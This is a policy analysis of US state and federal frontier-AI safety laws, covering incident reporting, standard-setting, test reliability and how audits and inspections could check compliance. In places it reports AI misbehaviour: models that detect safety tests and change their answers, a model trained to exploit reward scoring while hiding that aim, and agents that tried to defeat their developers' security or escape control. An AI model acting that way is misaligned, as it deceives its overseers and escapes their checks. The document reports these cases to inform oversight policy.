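The three laws share most of their definitions, duties and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the laws' sponsors coordinated them. The largest difference is that Illinois requires an independent audit.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
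|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Model report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Ban on retaliation, anonymous channel | None in the act | Anonymous channel, state hotline |
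| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |

New York also makes large developers register with a new state office, which opened its online portal on 10 November 2026.

John Bailey compares the three laws and defends their common approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that regulation should start by requiring transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

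### What the federal proposals would add

The FRONTIER Act would give each size of developer its own duties, on top of those below it.

| Developer | Main duties under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Model report; incident report within 72 hours |
| Large | Safety framework; yearly audit of compliance with it; registration; summary of internal-use risks every three months |
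| Very large | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier of whether its safeguards are adequate |

A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file, and a privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The under secretary would publish the list of registered companies.

The Warner bill's main additions are the 45 days of access and the mandatory security controls. It and the FRONTIER Act complement each other, since the FRONTIER Act has no waiting period and the state laws don't require security controls.

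Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The sponsors are still drafting the legislative text, which will determine whether companies would only have to submit evidence of their safety work or also have someone check it.

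### The duty of care

In Senate talks between Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, negotiators discussed a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

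A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Drivers, for example, owe one to pedestrians. The duty does not specify which precautions to take, so a developer could not meet it just by following its own framework. A court would have to decide whether the framework was good enough.

American courts have a well-known way of thinking about this. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

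B < P × L

Suppose better isolation for hacking tests costs $5 million a year and would prevent an accident that has a 1% yearly chance of causing $2 billion in damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so a reasonable company would pay for the isolation. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $2 million a year and the company may decline. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has such a record for models escaping their developers' control, and two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by more than a factor of ten.

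Courts also look at what others in the trade do, but they don't treat it as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. The court found the tugs' owners at fault even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The leading AI companies are now writing shared standards under the Joint Commitment. Those standards would be useful evidence of what is reasonable, but a judge could still find that the whole industry had been careless.

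Reasonable care is also stricter in one respect than the FRONTIER Act's test for very large developers, which compares a model's total benefits with its total catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion would pass that test, even if a $5 million safeguard would remove most of the danger. Under Hand's formula, the company would have to buy the safeguard.

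The drawback of a duty of care is that a developer can't be sure beforehand what an official or a judge will accept. Judges usually apply the formula after an accident, when they know what went wrong, whereas the commerce secretary would ask for proof in advance. A cautious company might spend heavily on documents that make it look careful. Congress could reduce the uncertainty with a safe harbour, a rule that a company has taken reasonable care if it meets a named technical standard. But someone would then have to write that standard, which a duty of care seemed to make unnecessary.

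### One incident, several deadlines

Suppose the Warner bill and the two House bills were in force alongside the state laws. A large developer opens its new model to outside testing on 1 March 2027. On 10 March it discovers a critical safety incident that all these rules cover, and immediately recognises it as one.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Access begins under the Warner bill |
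| 10 March | The developer discovers the incident |
| 11 March | 24-hour limit in California and under the FRONTIER Act, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| 13 March | 72-hour limit in New York and under the FRONTIER Act |
| 17 March | Seven-day limit under the AI Incident Reporting Act |
| 25 March | 15-day limit in California |
| 9 April | 30-day limit under the Warner bill |
| 15 April | Earliest release under the Warner bill |

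The Warner bill's deadlines can leave little or no time to act on an incident report before a model is released. The incident report is due on the 39th day of the testing period, six days before the model can go on sale. If the developer discovered the incident on 17 March or later, the report could arrive after the release. A shorter reporting deadline for incidents during the access period would solve this.

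The reporting deadlines may also run from different days. California counts from the day the company discovers the incident. The FRONTIER Act counts from when the company knows enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, much as the federal cyber-incident reporting law of 2022 does for critical infrastructure. If engineers saw strong signs of an escape on 10 March but the company confirmed it only on 18 March, the FRONTIER report would probably be due on 13 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 18 March, which would move the deadline to 2 April. Counting from reasonable belief gives companies less reason to investigate slowly, but officials will receive more false alarms.

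The 24-hour reports may go to an agency other than the AI overseer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would send them to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, so the developer would still have to send the under secretary a separate report within 72 hours.

### Is it paperwork, and does it favour large firms?

The Californian committee's own analysis gives solid support to the charge that the rules amount to paperwork, noting that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Supporters of stricter rules also find the existing transparency inadequate. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies said that companies had not been fully open about models escaping control.

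SB 53 makes developers' published promises binding and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Vague promises remain a weakness, which the mandatory controls and the duty of care are both meant to address.

Other critics think the duties are too heavy. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the RAISE Act on a list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, and the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* called fragmented regulation "a tax on experimentation". Complying with 50 different state codes would be expensive, but the three enacted laws on frontier models are so alike that one framework should nearly satisfy all three. The laws also let a developer meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier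 AI Laws* (2026).

One worry is that these laws favor large firms, because a fixed cost weighs more on a small company. Most small companies have no obligations under the laws, because they don't train models above the compute threshold. In practice, the RAISE Act applies to a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The objection is stronger among the companies that are covered.

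There is no reliable public estimate of what compliance would cost a frontier developer, but a hypothetical example can show how the burden varies with company size. Suppose the work takes 50 people at $400,000 each, or $60 million over three years. That is 6% of the $1 billion in AI spending over three years that qualifies a company as large under the FRONTIER Act. It is 0.6% of the $10 billion that qualifies a company as very large. The bill narrows this gap by requiring the verifier's assessments only for the biggest companies. The added cost would also be less than the total, because the leading developers already write frameworks and model reports.

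Delay could cost a developer far more than preparing documents. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a 45-day wait postpones $450 million of revenue. The developer can reduce that loss by running its own final tests during the same weeks. Its rivals would face the same wait, except for foreign competitors that don't sell in the United States.

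## Who would write the standards, and can safety be measured well enough to write them?

A safe harbour needs a named technical standard, and a licensed verifier needs a standard to check against, so somebody has to define what counts as safe enough. Choosing who does this is a political problem. Writing the standard is also a scientific problem, because the tests it would rely on are still unreliable.

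### Three ways to write a rule

A legislature that wants to keep AI models from helping a novice make a pathogen could prescribe a safeguard, a result or a process. A safeguard rule could, for example, require developers to remove detailed virology papers from training data. A result rule could require that novices using the model complete a set of laboratory tasks no more than 1.5 times as often as novices with only a search engine. A process rule could require the company to assess the risk, choose its own safeguards and record its reasons.

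An inspector can easily check whether a developer uses a prescribed safeguard, but the rule works only as well as the safeguard does. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five current practices: filtering training data, training a finished model to refuse, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing before release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering dangerous biology out of small models' training data held up well against attempts to retrain the models on it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. A company could therefore filter its data exactly as the law required and then connect the model to a search engine that supplied the papers it had filtered out.

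A standard that prescribes a result lets the company choose the method, so it should go out of date more slowly than one that prescribes the method. It fails when nobody can measure the result or when the product behaves differently during tests. Car emissions limits are standards of this kind, and Volkswagen evaded them for years with software that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of its diesels emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

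California's SB 53 mostly prescribes a process for developers to follow. Such a rule works even when officials know less than the company does, but a company can complete and document every step and still release a dangerous model. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argued in *Management-Based Regulation* that process rules suit industries where companies differ widely and regulators can't easily measure the outcome. Safety is clearly hard to measure in frontier AI, but it is less clear that the companies differ widely, since a handful of them build similar models in similar ways. That similarity leaves room for laws to prescribe more safeguards than they do now.

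### Who could do the writing

The obvious federal candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST has long written technical standards with industry, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models by agreement with their developers. But NIST isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make its standards binding. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Instead of relying on NIST, Congress could create a new board solely to write the standards, but the board would have to hire its experts before it could start.

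The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, reported in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a consensus was emerging on which dangers a safety framework should cover, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. METR, a research group that evaluates models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists thresholds for dangerous capabilities among the elements they share. The companies already largely agree on what a policy should cover, but each still chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them.

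Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments build on the practices industry has already developed but keep authority over the requirements. Governments would also have to test the most advanced models before release. This position is notable because Microsoft develops models itself, although the company may also expect its own practices to shape the requirements.

The European Union has tried joint drafting. Its AI Office appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and developers, academics and campaign groups commented on successive drafts. The Commission published the final text in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it meets its mandatory duties under the AI Act.

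The code's safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk. A developer that signs it has to:

- divide each such risk into tiers, defined by capabilities that it can measure, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached
- say which tiers it considers acceptable and why, allowing a margin for error
- go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable

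This rule requires developers to follow a process and ends with a prohibition. The developer still decides where to draw the line, but it must draw one, which SB 53 does not clearly require, and must send its reasoning to officials who can challenge it. The drafting took less than a year. Joint drafting also has a drawback, because companies that help write a rule will usually resist the parts that would bind them most. Meta took part in the wider debate and then refused to sign.

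China's approach gives officials more control. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, a standards committee that works under the country's internet regulator with research institutes and companies, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September. An appendix explains how to grade AI risks. The framework is guidance, not law, but the committee has issued three editions in three years.

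### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 California proposed to take over part of the writing itself. The new recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". They would also:

- require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
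- expand incident reporting
- make companies develop verified plans for containing a model and shutting it down, with a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input

The recommendations came out of an executive order Newsom had signed in September. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had tried to defeat their developers' security. Four outside experts advised the state: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. California had also just passed two laws that would supply some of the checkers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess model safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

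Under these recommendations, California would move from a transparency law to a substantive standard. The main proposals specify who should decide how safe a model must be, but they give no figure for acceptable risk. "All AI companies" is also a much larger group than the few that SB 53 covers, and a baseline for all of them would have to be very light to avoid burdening small firms that have never trained a frontier model.

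The cap on self-improvement would be especially hard to write because officials would have to choose what to measure. They might limit the share of a company's research computing that AI agents direct, but a company could get around this by having a human approve each experiment with one click. They might instead limit how fast capabilities grow, but then the cap would depend on the same capability tests as the rest of the standards.

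None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could still make the effort pointless by overriding state AI laws. The Senate negotiators' draft would have done so, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. His argument is weak when applied to three nearly identical transparency laws, but would be much stronger if California and New York each set their own safety level and a model passed in one state and failed in the other.

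### A hazard scale for AI

An unsigned proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the federal government grade models by how dangerous they are. Its complaint is that AI has "no common measuring stick", whereas nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories and each category has its own required safeguards. The scheme would work in this order:

1. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.
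2. They attach required safeguards to each level, with stronger protection for riskier models.
3. They test the levels against real incidents.
4. They publish the levels within six months, with a plan for putting them into effect.
5. Federal examiners working inside the leading companies check that each model's safeguards match its level.

For example, a cyber scale might put a model that finds known flaws in old software at level 1. A model that could break into a well-defended company network without help might be at level 3, where the rule would require isolated testing and checks on every customer. These levels are an illustration, as the proposal does not specify how many there would be or what any of them would require.

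Companies already use scales like this. Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels for its first safety policy in 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers almost the same three dangers as the proposal. The proposal differs in that the government would define the levels and safeguards, so models with the same abilities would face the same requirements whoever built them.

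The proposal does not make clear what would happen to a company that assigned a commercial model too low a level, because its penalties for concealing risks appear in a part about AI for military and intelligence missions.

### How good is the comparison with reactors and pathogens?

The Department of Energy categorises a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds. Each material has a threshold quantity. Where a building holds several materials, an analyst divides each quantity by its threshold and adds up the results. The building falls into the category if:

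(quantity₁ ÷ threshold₁) + (quantity₂ ÷ threshold₂) + … ≥ 1

A building with half the threshold amount of one material and six-tenths of the threshold amount of another scores 1.1, so it is in the category. Two inspectors with the same inventory will get the same answer, and finding a better way to handle the material does not make it more radioactive.

Nobody can do a sum like that for an AI model. Training compute is the nearest equivalent to an inventory, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A model's measured ability also depends on the instructions, software tools and working time that testers give it. Testers can prove that a model can break into a network by getting it to do so, but if they fail, a more skilful team might succeed next month. Test results therefore set only a minimum for a model's abilities, whereas a hazard category needs a maximum.

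Biosafety levels are a closer match. They run from 1, for harmless microbes on an open bench, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola, which researchers handle in sealed cabinets or pressurised suits. Experts set the level without a formula, by weighing how a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists, so a scale can be useful even when it depends on judgement. But those experts have records of real infections, and a microbe's basic traits usually stay the same for long enough to study, whereas developers replace their AI models every few months.

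AI models are also harder to contain. A laboratory can lock up a virus, and a reactor stays where it is, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Some safeguards on an AI scale would have to apply before the company knew which level the model had reached.

Loss of control fits the comparison worst, because people don't yet agree on what it means. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reviewed definitions from AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, then proposed a new scale that runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI rules, and the first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

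### How reliable are the tests?

The best evidence on whether AI helps people do biological work comes from an experiment in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices and randomly gave about half of them access to AI models, while the rest had only the internet. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

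The result is reassuring about those models, but a regulator would struggle to use it. The researchers estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The limit of 1.5 in the rule imagined earlier falls inside that range, so nobody could say whether the models had passed. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that 6.6% success rate would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The participants used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were on sale by the time the results came out in February 2026.

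*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), a written test from the same period, gave a very different impression. On its practical questions about laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A standard based on the written test would have put the models of 2025 at a high hazard level, and one based on the laboratory trial might not have. Both results can be right, since a novice may not know what to ask, or may have the correct instructions and still contaminate the sample. The written test is fast enough to run on every new model, so a sensible standard might use it for screening and reserve laboratory trials for models that score highly.

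Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's cars did. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. OpenAI reports that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news tracker. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their cheating software on purpose, but a model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. A developer could therefore honestly report good test results that don't reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use.

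Even without that complication, rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model completes n independent test tasks with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). After 100,000 tasks without a failure, the rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a popular model carrying out 100 million tasks a day would fail at about 3,000 of them. Aircraft engineers face the same limit on testing, but they can also calculate risk from the known failure rates of individual parts, and a neural network has no comparable set of parts.

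Cyber abilities are the easiest to measure, because a model either gets into the target system or it doesn't. But once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer separate one hazard level from the next. OpenAI's models recently solved what AIAIAI.FYI lists as the hardest British cybersecurity test.

### Write the standards now, or wait?

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the choice of when to regulate an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting too long leaves people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

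The case for waiting is that the tests are not yet good enough to base standards on. A hazard level with a bad threshold could let a dangerous model pass and give its developer an official certificate to show to a court. Companies would also train their models to pass whichever test the government chose, which would make that test less informative. The details of safety policies also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) put three new versions of its own policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July. Federal agencies often need more than a year to change a regulation, so the six months that the hazard-level proposal allows for a first edition would be very quick, and the second edition might take far longer.

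Those who want standards now reply that waiting also has drawbacks, and that nobody can say when the tests will be good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening them as capabilities grow. A deadline might improve the science, because few companies will pay for a laboratory trial with 640 people unless a rule requires one. China's yearly editions suggest a standards body can keep revising its work, although guidance is easier to revise than binding law.

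The argument for waiting is much weaker for some rules than for others. Officials could now write rules that require developers to isolate hacking tests or limit traffic from the machines that hold a model's weights, because those rules do not depend on measuring the model. Levels for cyber capability are feasible if someone keeps making harder tests. For biology, a written test could trigger closer study without deciding the matter alone. Loss of control probably has to stay under a process rule until researchers can at least agree on what to count.

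Congress could limit the damage from mistakes by putting the duty in the statute and the thresholds in regulations that expire after, say, 18 months unless the agency renews them. An expiry date would force a review, but a hostile administration could let the standards lapse by doing nothing. Keeping the old threshold in force until a new one replaced it would prevent that, but would sometimes mean enforcing a test that every model already passes.

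## How would compliance be checked, and what have checks found so far?

Even with a simple rule, such as isolating hacking tests from the internet, someone has to check whether the developer followed it. An outsider can read the company's documents, audit its records, test its models or work inside the company full time.

| Method | What the checker receives | What it can establish | What it misses |
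|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, sometimes unredacted | Whether the documents exist, cover the required subjects and agree with each other | Anything the company left out or got wrong |
| Independent audit | Internal records, logs and staff interviews, usually once a year | Whether the company did what it promised | Conduct that left no record, or that falls outside the auditor's sample |
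| Government testing | Query access, and sometimes the weights or a version without safeguards | What the model can do, and how easily its safeguards fail | How the company uses the model, and what later versions can do |
| Resident examiners | Daily access to systems, meetings and staff | Problems as they develop, including in models used only in-house | Teams they don't visit, and practices they have grown used to |

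Suppose a developer's framework promises to run hacking tests only on machines with no internet connection. Someone reading the developer's documents can confirm that the promise exists. An auditor can compare the test dates with the machines' network logs to check whether it was kept. Government testers can find out whether the model would break into other systems if it had a connection, but not whether it had one during the developer's tests. A resident examiner might hear an engineer ask for a connection while the request can still be refused.

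California and New York rely mainly on document review, the cheapest way to check compliance. But a company's framework can have a heading about outside assessors even if the company doesn't use any.

A company that kept every promise in a weak framework would pass an audit of those promises but could still fail a test of its products. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about an early draft of the FRONTIER Act, distinguishes an audit of whether a laboratory "lived up to its word" from an "independent crash test" of its products.

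### How much access does a checker need?

Many outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that a serious audit also needs the model's weights and information about how the company built it, such as the training data and internal test results.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, led by Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and to avoid revealing this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams is a very small sample, but the result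 is a reason not to be reassured when a tester with only query access finds nothing.

Governments have sometimes had deeper access. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute versions of its models without the usual safeguards, and that the institute had sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. An attack that combined these flaws with other steps let an outsider take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

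These tests found real faults, but OpenAI could have refused to allow them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model it is evaluating, through a programming interface or by other means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

### The auditor's conflict of interest

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. An auditor can keep the client without lying, by taking a small sample, accepting a convenient explanation or recording a narrow failure as a pass. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

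The best experimental evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the state's pollution regulator, which already required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke the certificate of an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements alone would have cost, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

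The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, when plants outside the scheme typically reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
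- In the second year pay depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat visits found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have tended to report readings just inside the limit, which would attract little attention.

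| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to repeat visits | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The plants had good reason to reduce pollution, because the regulator had shut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

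### How far does the experiment carry over to AI?

AI auditors would have the same motive for leniency, and it may be stronger because they would struggle to replace a client that is one of only half a dozen frontier developers. But repeat checks could work better than they did in Gujarat. Smoke varies from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested so that a second team can run the same evaluation on it.

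A simple calculation shows why spot checks deter cheating. If officials repeat a random 20% of an auditor's results, the chance that none of its false results is among them is roughly:

0.8ᵏ, where k is the number of false results

An auditor who falsifies one result has an 80% chance of escaping, but one who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance.

Other features of the experiment would be harder to copy in AI audits. Auditors in Gujarat measured known pollutants with standard equipment against a fixed limit, so a second reading could expose a false one. If two AI auditors disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, no instrument can show which is right, and paying for accuracy would in practice mean paying auditors to agree with whoever checks them. Random assignment would also help less in a market with three qualified auditors than it did with more than thirty audit firms.

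Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a single package, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would have achieved alone. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. For AI, the experiment is probably the best guide to factual checks, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported and whether its logs are complete. It is much less useful for judging how much risk is acceptable.

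### How the proposals respond

Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to give its licensed verifier access to unredacted records and assessments "at any time", according to Rep. Trahan's office. That would remove one obstacle to honest checking. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. However, the developer would still hire its own verifier, which leaves another obstacle in place. The verifier would risk losing its licence, but in Gujarat the risk of losing a certificate wasn't enough to ensure honest checking.

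Supporters of the bill see choice among verifiers as a strength. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in remarks that Capitol Releases published. Gujarat had a competitive market, and auditors there competed to sell cheap, favourable reports. Freedman adds that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. That would answer the objection if there were enough outcomes to judge verifiers by, but catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could keep a perfect record for years.

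Trahan has since moved closer to the Gujarat design. On 19 November 2026 she released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would guarantee evaluators access and have the government assign them to developers. As long as a developer can't veto the choice, an evaluator wouldn't have to please it to get hired. Two other parts of the Gujarat design would also matter: a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and having someone repeat a sample of the work. Congress might also bar evaluators from selling other services to the same company, as it did for accountants after Enron.

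Illinois's annual independent audits of large developers will begin in 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* predicts that such auditors will work like financial accounting firms, investigating both safety protocols and legal compliance. In 2002, Congress created a body to oversee the accounting firms that audit public companies. That body decides who may audit, investigates failures and sets fines. Annual audits of AI developers would be considerably more useful if a similar body oversaw the auditors.

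Under Senator Cantwell's framework, the government and outside groups would continuously test models against standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and independent audits would confirm compliance. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division makes sense because officials can't share classified weapons knowledge with every testing firm. Continuous testing would also catch changes that a single test before release would miss. But the framework has no bill text yet, and its sponsors haven't decided how to enforce it.

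### Examiners inside the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned proposal for federal hazard levels, would place federal examiners inside the leading companies. In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed a similar arrangement with independent auditors, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

Nuclear power is the clearest model for on-site inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Federal rules require the plant to give them an office and the same immediate access its own employees have. Staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. The commission also limits how long inspectors may stay at one site, because inspectors who work beside the staff for years may start to see the plant as the staff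 do. The largest American banks also have examiners on their premises.

A resident at an AI company could read internal evaluation results before anyone edited them for publication and follow a model from the start of training. Residents would be most useful for models that a company never releases, since no customer or outside researcher can test those.

Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the plant. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by one of its offices, although federal regulators had dozens of examiners at the bank. Senate investigators later found that the bank had omitted important data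 about those trades from its reports to its regulator.

An AI company would be harder to inspect than a nuclear reactor in some ways, because a training run is mostly code and numbers on remote servers that an inspector can't walk around. Resident inspectors would need their own access to those systems and enough skill to know which of several thousand experiments to ask about. It would also help if they could bring in specialists for occasional short visits, because the specialists wouldn't have grown used to the company's habits.

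### What checks have found so far

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is already in force, and there is little public evidence about compliance from its first year. The state doesn't have to start publishing anonymous summaries of incident reports until 2027.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, is named after a principle set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) before the law passed. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. A year after the law passed, much of that verification was still to come. The report offers guidance on carrying out the law and does not assess which companies have complied. It says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework should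 be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. It also concludes that the state will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required those safeguards only when such a model could also work on its own for long periods. Outsiders could spot the possible violation because OpenAI had to publish its framework, but deciding who was right meant interpreting a sentence that OpenAI had written and could revise.

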